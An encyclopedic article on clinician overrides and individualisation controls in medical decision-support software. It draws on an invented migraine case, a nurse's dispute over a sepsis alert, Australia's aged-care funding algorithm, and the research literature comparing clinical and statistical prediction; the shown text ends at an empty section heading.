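# Individualisation options and clinician overrides in medical AI

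## What individualisation options and overrides are

Hospitals and clinics use software that recommends diagnoses, treatments and doses for individual patients. If a clinician thinks a recommendation does not fit her patient, she can change what the software bases it on so that it produces a different one. A control that lets her do this is an individualisation option. She can also leave the recommendation unchanged and act against it, which is an override.

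In an invented example, a 52-year-old bus driver has frequent migraines, and the clinic's software recommends propranolol to reduce the number of attacks. Propranolol is a non-selective beta-blocker, so it acts on the airways as well as the heart and can narrow the airways dangerously in someone with asthma. The driver has asthma, but another practice diagnosed it years ago and the diagnosis never reached this clinic's records. The doctor finds out because she notices an inhaler in his shirt pocket.

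She can add the asthma to the record and run the software again. If the developers included the relevant rule, propranolol drops off the list. The rule is routine. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in which the US Food and Drug Administration explains which of these programs it regulates as medical devices, gives a warning against non-selective beta-blockers in asthma as an example. She can also change the goal, if the software has a setting for it. The driver would rather have an extra attack each month than feel drowsy at the wheel, so sedating drugs would move down the list.

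Or she can ignore the recommendation and order candesartan, a blood-pressure drug that doctors also use against migraine. The driver avoids propranolol either way. But if she overrides the AI without correcting the record, the next doctor who opens it will see propranolol recommended again.

### Predictions, recommendations and automatic actions

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient. The FDA includes reminders, ready-made sets of orders, data summaries and diagnostic aids in this category. The type of output the software produces matters most for overriding.

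A prediction states how likely an outcome is, such as death within a year of a lung transplant. Strictly speaking, a doctor can override a recommendation but can only disbelieve a prediction, because a prediction does not propose an action. FDA's example of a recommendation is a prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, a disorder of heart rhythm. The agency distinguishes such lists from a specific "output or directive". However, where only one option is clinically appropriate, it does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that recommends just that option, provided the software meets the other criteria.

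Some software acts unless a person vetoes it. An automated insulin pump, for example, changes the dose based on glucose readings without waiting for approval. Ordinary prescribing screens contain milder versions. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study with administrators and prescribers, describes forms pre-filled with three, five or seven days' supply. The prescriber still has to sign, but the patient gets the pre-filled amount unless the prescriber changes it. A distracted doctor can therefore accept a default without considering it, whereas ignoring software that only recommends leaves the patient's treatment as it was.

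### Where a person can intervene

Between the patient's data and the treatment there are several places where someone can step in. Few systems offer all of them.

| Point | What the person changes | In the bus driver's case | Who can hold the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The facts that the software works from | Add the asthma | Clinician or patient; the developer decides which facts the software accepts |
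| Goals and weights | What the treatment is for, and how much each benefit and harm counts | Put alertness ahead of fewest attacks | Patient, usually through the clinician; developer or hospital for the starting values |
| Threshold | The predicted probability above which the system advises action | Advise a daily drug only if frequent attacks are likely to continue | Hospital or developer; in some designs the clinician |
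| Excluded treatments | The options that the software may offer | Strike out all beta-blockers | Clinician for one patient, hospital for everyone |
| Choice among options | Which item on the list to take | Take the second drug | Clinician and patient together |
| Final order | What the patient actually receives | Order a drug that was not on the list | Clinician; the patient can refuse |

A system is value-flexible if its recommendations change with the individual patient's goals and priorities. This requires a control of the kind in the second row of the table, which a program can lack even if it offers many of the other kinds.

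It matters who holds a control, as well as whether it exists, because a hospital that raises a threshold for everybody has configured the system without fitting it to any one patient. Such configuration can still be sensible. In *Approaches to Standardizing Override Reasons for Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2025) imagine surgeons who keep overriding a warning about high-dose opioids because "benefits outweigh risks"; the health system might then adjust the alert's threshold for short-term pain after surgery. But local settings do not guarantee a good fit. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found high override rates for dose-range alerts and for an alert on the chemotherapy drug vincristine,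 even though staff had already tailored both to local practice.

Patients can also have some control. In one of FDA's examples, a program drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment based on the diagnosis, other illnesses, age, sex and the patient's preferences, and a clinician then revises and finalises it. Boxwala and colleagues describe how a patient or caregiver may decline a recommendation, either directly in an app or by telling the clinician, who records the reason.

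The developer arguably has the most power, since everyone else can only use the controls that the developer built. If the software has no field for drowsiness, nobody can enter the driver's preference. Developers also decide how clearly the software shows that information is missing. The FDA recommends that software show the clinician missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. A line reading "asthma: not recorded" would have prompted the doctor's question even without the inhaler.

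Clinicians draw on the patient's history, test results, colleagues' opinions, what the patient wants and their own intuition, according to *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)*, guidance from Health Education England, the body that trained England's health service staff. Some of this never becomes data, so no set of input fields will hold all of it. The final order is the last point at which clinicians can take the rest into account, and the guidance leaves ultimate responsibility for the decision with them.

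The reasons that people give for overriding show how much could have gone in earlier. Boxwala, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *An Initial Taxonomy of Override Reasons for PC CDS Recommendations* (the initials stand for patient-centred clinical decision support), gathered reasons from 30 articles and another 150 from six organisations that run or sell such systems. They sorted them into six groups:

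- the advice does not apply to the patient;
- it arrived in a poor context, for instance at the wrong moment in the work;
- the recipient disputes the evidence;
- the recipient worries about the health outcome;
- the advice conflicts with the patient's preferences or values;
- following it is inconvenient or not feasible.

The driver's asthma belongs in the first group and his dislike of drowsiness in the fifth. Both could have been inputs to the software. A doctor using the software cannot enter a dispute over the evidence as an input, because only whoever maintains the software can settle how it treats that evidence.

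### How hard an override can be

An override can mean declining something the software recommended, such as a screening test, or going ahead with something it warned against, such as a drug on the patient's allergy list. In both cases, the software's designers decide how much effort the override takes.

The easiest alert to override is a passive one, which displays information without interrupting the doctor, so she can ignore it without doing anything. A pop-up requires a click to dismiss.

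Overriding an alert takes more effort when the doctor has to give a reason. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a blood-pressure alert for people with chronic kidney disease that opened with an order already ticked. A doctor who did not want the order clicked "do not order", and then had to either postpone the alert to the next visit or pick a justification. The choices were repeating the measurement, ordering a different dose, talking to the patient, reviewing the chart, and "other". A doctor who clicked "accept" could still cancel before signing. The system recorded "will order different dose" as an override, although a doctor who picked it presumably agreed that the patient needed the drug.

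Further up the scale, the doctor needs someone else's approval, such as a pharmacist's. Beyond that, she has no override at all, either because nobody on the ward can lift the block or because the option has been removed. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records*, a review, found three studies in which hospitals had removed an order, such as a laboratory test, from the ordering system or from the clinician's list of preferred tests. The review calls this "restriction of choice". Because there is no alert to dismiss, it leaves no entry in the override record, the stored data on who departed from a recommendation, when, and for what stated reason.

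A soft stop is a warning that the clinician can override, sometimes only after giving a reason. A hard stop either prevents the action or requires a third party to override it. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) defines hard stops the same way, but its definition of a soft stop requires the user to enter a reason before proceeding.

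The term "hard stop" is not always used this way. In the North Carolina study, it means any alert that demands a response, so a compulsory tick-box would qualify. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, a trade-press report on the review by Powers and colleagues, opens with that looser meaning and later quotes the stricter one. Anyone comparing results on "hard stops" therefore has to check which kind of alert each hospital used.

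A block at the last step can also lead users to change what they entered earlier. TechTarget recounts a study in which researchers suspected that users entered false values in certain fields to stay under the limit that triggered a hard stop. That is also an override, made through the inputs, and it leaves a false value in the record. Blocks can also delay treatment. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a near hard stop that caused clinically important delays.

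The override rate is the share of a system's recommendations or alerts that clinicians do not follow. Boxwala and colleagues report rates as high as 90 percent in some cases, but the figure depends on what researchers count. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* counts an override when the doctor leaves the order unchanged after an alert or writes an identical prescription within 48 hours. The investigators added the second criterion after noticing that many doctors changed the order and later prescribed the original again. The rate also does not show whether the doctors were right. To determine that, reviewers have to examine the cases against stated criteria. An override that they judge right for the patient, as they readily would the bus driver's, is called an appropriate override.

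### Rules, learned models and language models

What people can adjust also depends on how the software produces its output. A rule-based alert follows a written condition, such as warning the doctor if she orders a non-selective beta-blocker for a patient with asthma. The hospital can usually rewrite that condition, change its dose limits, lower its severity or switch it off, and a doctor who overrides the alert can see exactly what she is rejecting. What a machine-learning model learned from past patients is spread across a large set of numbers that nobody edits by hand. The hospital can move the threshold and the doctor can correct the inputs, but a deeper change generally means retraining. Health Education England points out that the features of the data that make a prediction unreliable for a particular patient are often unknown, so the doctor also has less to go on when she disagrees.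 A language model, which writes text in reply to text, is the easiest to adjust, because the doctor can type that the patient has asthma and drives a bus without needing a field for either. It is also the least predictable, because the same facts in different words may produce different advice, and an exclusion she stated in one message may not hold in a later answer. Unless the hospital has linked the model to its ordering system, the software doesn't register when she departs from its advice.

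### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Every control so far assumes a clinician who is paying attention. Her attention can fail in two ways, and they lead to opposite mistakes.

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention to warnings that comes from seeing too many of little use. A doctor who has closed thirty pointless pop-ups may also close the next one, even if it is an important warning about asthma. The idea is familiar but poorly measured. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate.

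A high override rate does not prove alert fatigue. Ray and colleagues cite a study in which drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. They reason that fatigued doctors would dismiss every type of alert at much the same rate. These doctors may instead have misjudged one type, perhaps because its design hid how serious the interaction was. The remedy would then be a clearer warning, and cutting the number of alerts might do little. They propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

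Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where the clinician follows bad advice, from errors of omission, where she fails to act because nothing prompted her. In the bus driver's case, signing for propranolol with his inhaler in plain view would be an error of commission, and never asking about his lungs because no warning had appeared would be an error of omission. The FDA also says that urgency makes the bias worse because the clinician has no time to consider anything else.

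Cutting alerts to reduce alert fatigue can therefore increase automation bias, because doctors may start to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong.

People who accept all of this still disagree about how to set the controls. Some would always leave the final decision to the clinician, while others would limit overrides where clinicians too often reject good advice. A third group would focus on letting clinician and patient adjust recommendations before anyone has a reason to override them.

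## The case for leaving the final decision to the clinician

People who would leave the final decision to the clinician mostly accept that software can help her, but they want her to have the last word when she and the software disagree. National Nurses United (NNU), the largest US union of registered nurses, has argued for this for longer than most. The union does not rule out that AI could help its members, but it objects to how hospitals have introduced it, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. Cathy Kennedy, an NNU president who recently retired after 46 years of nursing, told him that AI cannot match a nurse at "looking at a situation critically, individualizing the care". The union also campaigns for more nurses and legal minimum staffing, so it has an interest in showing that software cannot do a nurse's job. That doesn't make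 it wrong, but it is a reason to look closely at the cases and figures.

### The sepsis alert at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, was looking after a man with leukaemia when an alert flagged him for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken his leukaemia into account. Her explanation is plausible, because many sepsis alerts treat an abnormal white-cell count as a warning sign, and leukaemia makes that count abnormal even without sepsis.

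A nurse understood her hospital's rules to require that she follow the sepsis protocol once the software had flagged a patient. She could override it only with a physician's approval, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. So she drew a flagged patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review, relaying a Wall Street Journal story of 15 June 2023, quotes her on the distress of cases where "I know the right thing to do and I can't do it".

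The hospital gave the Journal a different account of its rules. It said an alert is a starting point for assessment and recommends steps such as the blood draw without requiring them. A nurse who feels strongly that a protocol makes no sense for her patient should use her judgement and contact the physician, according to the hospital. It also said it does not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they do something blatantly against standards of care.

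In both accounts, a nurse who disagrees with the alert calls a physician. They differ on whether she may delay the blood draw on her own authority and what happens to her if she is wrong. Beebe described a hard stop, since a third party had to lift it, while the hospital described a soft one. The software could have been the same in both cases. A policy that permits overrides won't help nurses much if they believe the hospital will punish them for a bad one.

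The negative result does not show whether the hospital was wrong to want the test. Sepsis kills quickly and a blood draw is usually a small harm, so a hospital might reasonably accept many negative tests for each case it catches. A patient whose immune defences are weakened by leukaemia is in more danger from both the needle and undetected sepsis.

NNU's survey of 1,042 registered nurses suggests that other nurses have faced the same problem. Becker's reports that 24 percent of them, about 250 nurses, said AI had prompted them to make choices on care or staffing that they believed were not in patients' best interest. The survey's other percentages are shares of those 250:

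| Could the nurse override the algorithm? | Share of the 24 percent | Approximate number of nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17 percent | 43 |
| Only with a physician's or supervisor's permission | 34 percent | 85 |
| No | 31 percent | 78 |

Becker's does not account for the remaining 18 percent. On these figures, about 16 percent of all nurses surveyed had met a prompt they thought was bad and could not reject alone. Becker's also does not say how the union recruited the nurses. If it invited them through its own channels, those with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, and the percentages would overstate the problem among US nurses generally. The survey also relies on nurses' beliefs about their patients' interests, some of which may have been mistaken.

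### Facts that the software lacks

The clinician can see and hear the patient, while the software has only the data that someone entered or a device measured. A doctor might, for example, notice that a patient is carrying an inhaler that isn't in the record.

According to Becker's, a team at Columbia University built a model called Concern, which tracks how often nurses check on a patient and what kind of checks they make. More frequent checks, together with notes such as "seems off", correlated strongly with the patient getting worse. In initial results, the model gave warning five to 26 hours before traditional methods did, so the nurses had evidently noticed something that those methods missed.

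Concern also shows how the argument can weaken. Once software counts the nurses' visits, it has some of the information that only the nurses had before. But greater accuracy would not fully answer the argument. A system could be right about 99 patients in 100 and still recommend propranolol for the hundredth because nobody had recorded his asthma. In a given disagreement, the argument depends on whether the clinician knows something the software was never given.

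Clinicians often cannot tell what an alert is based on. Beebe complained that when an algorithm flags a patient as septic, she can't know why. If the alert had listed its inputs, she could have checked whether leukaemia was among them. Pozzi (2026) notes that some writers want people to be able to overrule an AI system when they cannot verify its output. Clinicians can rarely verify the output of a learned model, so this rule would let them reject most of it, including correct advice.

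### Findings that do not fit the patient

Even if the record is complete, the recommendation rests on what happened to other people, and this patient may differ from them in a way that matters. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* argues that nurses, teachers, social workers and aged-care assessors use judgement because rules are always incomplete and every client is unique.

This can happen even with a good system. In an invented example, a sepsis alert flags 1,000 patients and is right about 800 of them. Fifty of the 1,000 have leukaemia, and the alert is right about only ten of them. The hospital can truthfully say that the alert is right 80 percent of the time, but for patients with leukaemia it is right only 20 percent of the time. An experienced oncology nurse may notice this long before anyone calculates it.

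However, a patient's uniqueness is not enough to justify an override. Every patient differs from the average in many ways, most of which are irrelevant to the treatment, so this argument alone would justify overriding every recommendation. The nurse needs some reason to think that this particular difference changes the answer, as Beebe had with the leukaemia.

Better software makes that requirement stricter. In *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that an algorithm can outperform a physician only by disagreeing with her. If a doctor gives the right yes-or-no answer for 80 patients in 100 and the software for 90, they must disagree about at least ten patients, and the software's whole advantage comes from those disagreements. A doctor who overrides it every time they disagree will be right for only 80, as she would be without it. Marwaha and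 colleagues add that physicians do not know how to use information that conflicts with their expectations, even when it might lead them to the right answer.

This argument would therefore apply to fewer patients if the system were far more accurate. Those patients would mostly be people with rare conditions or unusual combinations of illnesses. Developers have the least data on them, so high overall accuracy would be little evidence of how well the system works for them.

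### Answering for the decision

It is unfair to blame someone for an outcome she could not change. If a hospital, court or professional regulator will hold the clinician accountable for a decision, she has to be able to make it.

At present, the clinician usually has to answer for the final decision. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* sets out the view of malpractice insurers, who have a commercial interest in careful doctors. Insurers hold that a practitioner who signs off on an AI system's misdiagnosis is liable, and that following the AI does not automatically meet the legal standard of care. They also want clinicians to record why they agreed or disagreed with the software, which would make little sense if clinicians had no choice. Pozzi lists several guidelines that say humans should be able to overrule AI, including the Montreal Declaration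 of 2018 and, in law, the EU's AI Act.

This argument holds however accurate the system is. Even if it erred only once in 10,000 cases, someone would have to answer for that case, and it would be just as unfair to hold a nurse accountable for a decision they had no say in.

The argument from responsibility rules out giving the decision to one party and the blame to another, but the hospital or the developer could take on both. A nurse who drew blood on the hospital's orders would then answer only for drawing it properly. To justify giving the clinician the final decision, supporters of the argument also have to show that a clinician is the right person to answer to the patient. Many patients would presumably agree, since they can question the clinician in person.

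### The patient's refusal

The man with leukaemia could have refused the blood draw. In most legal systems, an adult who understands what is at stake may refuse a test or treatment, even when there are excellent reasons for it. Someone must then be able to cancel the order. If the nurse cannot, his refusal has no effect until she finds someone who can.

No improvement in the software would weaken this argument. Even if a system could predict with complete certainty that a drug would halve the bus driver's migraines, he could still turn it down. But the right to refuse is his, so it does not justify a doctor in overriding a recommendation that he wants to follow. Nor does it oblige her to prescribe whatever he asks for.

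Some designs make it easy for a patient's refusal to get lost. Shared CAIRE, a British research project on AI decision support, looked at several arrangements, including one in which the tool deals directly with patients outside the consulting room and a clinician is expected to approve or veto the result later. A patient who says no to the tool has to rely on that refusal reaching the clinician, and on the clinician having a real chance to act on it.

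### A system without an override: home care in Australia

A physician at UC Davis could at least set the alert aside, but in Support at Home, Australia's home-care programme, no one at the assessment can change the software's result, including an assessor who disagrees with it.

The programme pays for services that let older people stay in their own homes. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile*, two algorithms then determine the level of funding and the person's priority in the queue. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts the cost of an error of one level at between $5,300 and $20,000 a year. Although the tool allots money and does not choose treatments, it is related to the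 systems in hospitals because its inputs come from clinical assessment and its output limits the care that a person can get.

The lack of an override was a deliberate choice. The health department piloted the tool from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. The consultants Taylor Fry reviewed the pilot data, and the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released their review under freedom-of-information law. They mainly judged whether the data could support a classification system that would run alongside funding assessments. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a while before any money depended on it, and they did not examine whether it would perform well enough to justify removing the human decision-maker. They also found that assessors had made very little use of the cognition tests in the first half of the pilot.

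The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence to a Senate inquiry that the decision to remove the override dates from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Liao writes in Aged Care Guide that the department had promised assessors an override in early guidance. The assessment manual for the programme's launch on 1 November 2025 kept an override, but only for residential care and short-term pathways such as end-of-life care. Assessors were not to use it to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of home support.

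The department defended the algorithm in its talking points on grounds of consistency, saying it would allocate funding to older people according to clinical need, in the same way everywhere. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, later claimed that bringing back assessors' discretion could cost $6 billion to $11 billion and lengthen waits by around five months, figures that Pearls and Irritations' *Aged care assessments need experts not algorithms* calls unsubstantiated. Consistency and cost are both stronger reasons here than they would be for a doctor treating a patient. Assessors draw on a shared budget, so one who is generous in Perth may leave less for someone in Hobart, whereas a doctor who picks a different migraine drug takes nothing from her other patients.

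Complaints followed, and SBS News reports that by March 2026, 989 people had asked for a review of their result, compared with 178 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. Reviewers had finished 606 cases and found that 132 of them, about 22 percent, needed reassessment. The health minister, Mark Butler, called the number of changed decisions "vanishingly small", which may be true as a share of all assessments. Neither that share nor the 22 percent is the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result, while some people with wrong results are surely too ill or too tired to ask. The Australian and New Zealand Society for Geriatric Medicine labelled the tool "unsafe", according to HelloCare (2026).

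The government answered that people were already involved. In the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae stressed that a person carries out the clinical part of every assessment. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*, the department also attributed inappropriate results to the assessors who had entered the information. The assessors were therefore blamed for results they had no power to correct, which the argument from responsibility condemns.

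HelloCare reports that by late June 2026 assessors could correct clerical errors in what they had entered but still could not change the funding decision. This gives an assessor who is convinced that the result is wrong an incentive to change the answers, since that is now the only way to get a different result. Researchers suspected hospital staff of similarly entering false values to avoid a hard stop.

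The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended changing the law so that assessors could replace the algorithm's decision in appropriate circumstances. A Senate committee has since called for a similar change, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the government has promised an independent review for the first half of 2027. The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

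The Ombudsman's report supports clinical judgement less strongly than the headlines suggest. SocialMag notes that his investigation did not measure whether the algorithm is clinically sound, so he did not show that assessors would do better. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair* reports his finding that the department had not verified whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications that the rules require. Those qualifications should be checked before assessors are given the final decision.

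### The objection that clinicians are inconsistent

One objection to giving clinicians the final decision is that they are less consistent than software. Two assessors can judge the same person differently, and a doctor may decide one way in the morning and another at the end of a long shift. Comparisons of statistical and clinical prediction, which are part of the case for limiting overrides, strengthen this objection. Physicians may also fail to catch the software's mistakes. Vinas, Blanco and Matute, in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, ran two experiments in which an AI system wrongly classified fictitious patients as having high or low sensitivity. The physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted the AI.

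Banning overrides improves consistency less than it seems to, because it removes only the variation introduced at the last step. In Australia, the assessors whose judgement the government distrusts also fill in the tool. If two of them see a woman's memory problems differently, they will enter different answers, and her level of funding may depend on who visits.

An algorithm can also be consistent but wrong. The Hindustan Times article warns that the algorithm may give systematically less funding than experts would. This error would affect everyone in the same position, whereas individual assessors' errors at least partly cancel out across the population. That doesn't help a person whose own assessor got it wrong, but she can ask for another assessor, while rerunning the algorithm on the same answers would give her the same result.

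The objection leaves the arguments from responsibility and refusal intact, because neither depends on clinicians being good at prediction. It does weaken the arguments from missing facts and poor fit, which depend on the clinician recognising exceptions. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* proposes using the algorithm as a guide and letting assessors override it when the circumstances warrant. That works best when the clinician can name the circumstance, such as leukaemia or an inhaler, because a colleague can then check it. A hunch is harder to check. The Columbia results suggest that nurses' unease is informative, but if a nurse can't say what is bothering her, her colleagues may only learn whether she was right from what happens to the patient.

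## The case for limiting overrides

The psychologist Paul Meehl, who mostly defended formulas, gave the best-known example of a justified override. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), he imagined an equation that predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Using facts such as his age and academic field, it puts the chance at 90 percent. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the equation, and nobody could have built in every rare event that might keep him at home.

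The bus driver's inhaler is a broken leg in Meehl's sense: a rare, decisive fact that the software never received. People who want to limit overrides accept that such facts exist, but they argue that clinicians think they have found one much more often than they have, and that these mistakes harm patients.

### People against formulas

Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the evidence in her head, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed rule combines it. Later authors also call the second method mechanical prediction. He found 16 to 20 studies that had tried both, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better (quoted in Pollock, *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*).

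The formulas were often crude. In one study, a clerk predicted the first-term grades of 162 students at the University of Minnesota by putting each student's high school rank and aptitude score into an equation. The university's counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, predicted the grades no better, even though they also had an interview with each student, several more tests and an eight-page form.

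In another study, skilled readers of social-work interviews rated specific features of each case, and a simple index built from their ratings correlated 0.52 with the clients' later progress in 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted progress directly from the same interviews, their predictions had no predictive value and they disagreed with one another. They had noticed things that mattered but couldn't combine them into a useful prediction. If doctors are similar, they may do better to enter what they notice and let the software combine it, as an individualisation option allows.

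Neither study let the person see the formula's answer first, as a doctor with decision support does, but a third study did. Fourteen counsellors forecast the grades of 543 new students. Those who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula alone, so their adjustments reduced its accuracy, though the effect was only of borderline statistical significance. The formula still helped the weakest counsellors, who predicted as well as the good ones when they could use it.

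*Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) concludes that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula generally find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. The paper also answers the objection that group statistics do not apply to a unique individual. Meehl's own book quotes an early version of this objection from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who denied that a delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of reoffending just because 80 percent of such delinquents do. The 1989 paper replies that someone who had to play Russian roulette once would still have reason to choose a gun with one bullet over a gun with five, even though the event is unique.

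Meehl was cautious about his 1954 result. Nearly all the studies he reviewed were about predicting success in training or schooling, reoffending, or recovery from a major psychosis, and he complained that they included too little information about the clinicians' skill.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), the largest later comparison, pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two methods. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, while clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two methods were about equally accurate. In a preface to a later edition of his book, Meehl wrote that clinicians did better in no more than 5 percent of these studies, which is slightly lower than the analysis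 found.

Clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. This counts against the argument that a doctor should make the final decision because she has talked to the patient. An interview may occasionally provide a "broken leg", a rare fact that justifies an override, but it also provides many vivid details that predict nothing.

The meta-analysis supports limits on overrides only indirectly. Most of its comparisons were between a person and a formula, but a hospital has to choose between a doctor who can override the software and one who can't. In many of the studies the two methods were about equally accurate, so following the person would have lost little accuracy. The studies also concerned predictions, which turn out right or wrong. A formula's record on outcomes can't settle a different kind of question, such as whether the bus driver should accept more migraines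 in return for staying alert.

### A duty to defer

Some philosophers have argued that clinicians can be obliged to follow software that is more reliable than their own judgement. In *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist who disagrees with an algorithm about how to classify a skin lesion. Their confidence levels are about equal, and she cannot find out how the algorithm reached its answer. Because experts' opinions probably went into training and validating the algorithm, her position is something like that of a doctor outvoted by several colleagues. Grote and Berens write that deferring "would seem like a reasonable choice".

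The comparison with a vote is weaker if the experts who labelled the images all tended to misread the same kind of lesion. The algorithm will then probably have learned their mistake, and having many experts does not correct it. Grote and Berens mainly argue that algorithms bring trade-offs, both in what clinicians can know and in what they ought to do, and they do not recommend that clinicians always defer to the algorithm.

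Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue for a stronger duty. A general practitioner who is unsure how to read an MRI scan should adopt a specialist's opinion, because the specialist knows more and is more reliable. If an AI system outperformed the specialist in all the same ways, the same reasoning would oblige the specialist to follow the AI. They call this an epistemic obligation, a duty about what to believe, and it holds only if everything else is equal. A clinician might be excused, for instance, if she has practical know-how that no software can encode, or if the patient has a right to withdraw from AI-assisted care.

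Bjerring and Busch's argument depends mostly on the assumption that the system is superior, which they state openly. They also assume that such systems will eventually have more information than even expert clinicians, which rules out broken-leg cases, where the clinician knows a relevant fact that the system lacks. Present systems often have less information than clinicians. One study they cite tested a system that used retinal scans to recommend how urgently to refer patients. It made errors in 5.5 percent of cases, against 6.7 and 6.8 percent for the two best specialists. But the gap between the system and clinicians narrowed considerably when the clinicians also had the patient's history and notes, as they normally would.

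Even with these assumptions, Bjerring and Busch concede that deference conflicts with patient-centred care, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. They imagine a patient, Mary, whose risk of an aggressive breast cancer is estimated at 92 percent by a network that draws on hundreds of variables, and nobody can explain why. In a second version, the network ranks removal of both breasts well above a hormonal treatment that Mary would strongly prefer. Her doctor can tell her the rankings and the side effects, but not why her preferred treatment scored so low. Bjerring and Busch think this leaves her unable to make a properly informed choice.

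One reply is that doctors already prescribe drugs whose workings nobody understands. Bjerring and Busch answer that the doctor can at least describe who took part in the drug's trials and how large the benefit was. That doesn't seem to set drugs apart, since a developer could publish much the same facts about an AI system, including how often its rankings had proved right for women like Mary. Those facts wouldn't explain her own result, but drug trials don't explain individual patients' results either.

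Bjerring and Busch leave the conflict unresolved. Separating the doctor's belief from Mary's decision eases part of it. A doctor can accept that surgery is most likely to remove the cancer, because the software estimates this more accurately than he does, and still help Mary choose the hormonal treatment. The duty to defer would restrict his right to replace the system's estimate with his own, but not her right to refuse surgery.

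Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that deference also creates a problem of answerability, because patients expect a doctor to explain her reasons and one who deferred to an opaque system can only point to its track record. They also observe that accuracy is a better measure for diagnoses than for treatment recommendations. The case for deference is therefore much stronger when the software reads a scan than when it recommends a drug.

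### The standard that an override has to meet

Marwaha and colleagues point out that when software is better than a doctor, its advantage lies in the cases where it contradicts her. This makes it harder for her to defer to the software, and it implies a standard for her overrides.

In the earlier example, the doctor is right about 80 patients in 100 and the software is right about 90. If they never both get the same patient wrong, they disagree about 30 patients, and the software is right on 20 of those and the doctor on the other ten. She could improve on the software, because overriding it on only those ten would make all 100 answers right. But if she overrides it on a random half of the 30, the expected total is 85, which is worse than the 90 the software gets without her.

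If both kinds of mistake matter equally, the clinician's overrides improve the overall result only when more than half of them are right. Before she considers anything particular about the patient, her chance of being right when she disagrees with this software is at most one in three, and it is lower if she and the software sometimes err on the same patients. She therefore needs a reason strong enough to raise that chance above one half, as a broken leg easily does.

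Few clinicians seem ready to think in this way. In the survey *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 687 of 833 respondents agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 70 agreed that the algorithm's should prevail. Meehl, who grew impatient with this attitude, thought it was unethical to use a worse method of prediction. In 1986 he called the warmer feeling such a method gives the person predicting "a shabby excuse indeed" for using it.

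Marwaha and colleagues conclude that software must not only give accurate advice but also change physicians' minds when they are wrong. They suggest better training and structured protocols for how physicians and software interact. Such a protocol might have the doctor record her own view before the software displays its advice. A disagreement about alerts between two hospital physicians in The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First* makes this attractive. Brodkin values alerts as a check on a doctor who clings to a first impression or stops looking too early. Patel describes opening a chart and seeing a sepsis banner before he has read the history, so the alert becomes his first impression. If the doctor has already recorded her view, the alert can still correct her, and she is less likely to absorb its answer without noticing.

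### Designs that make overriding harder

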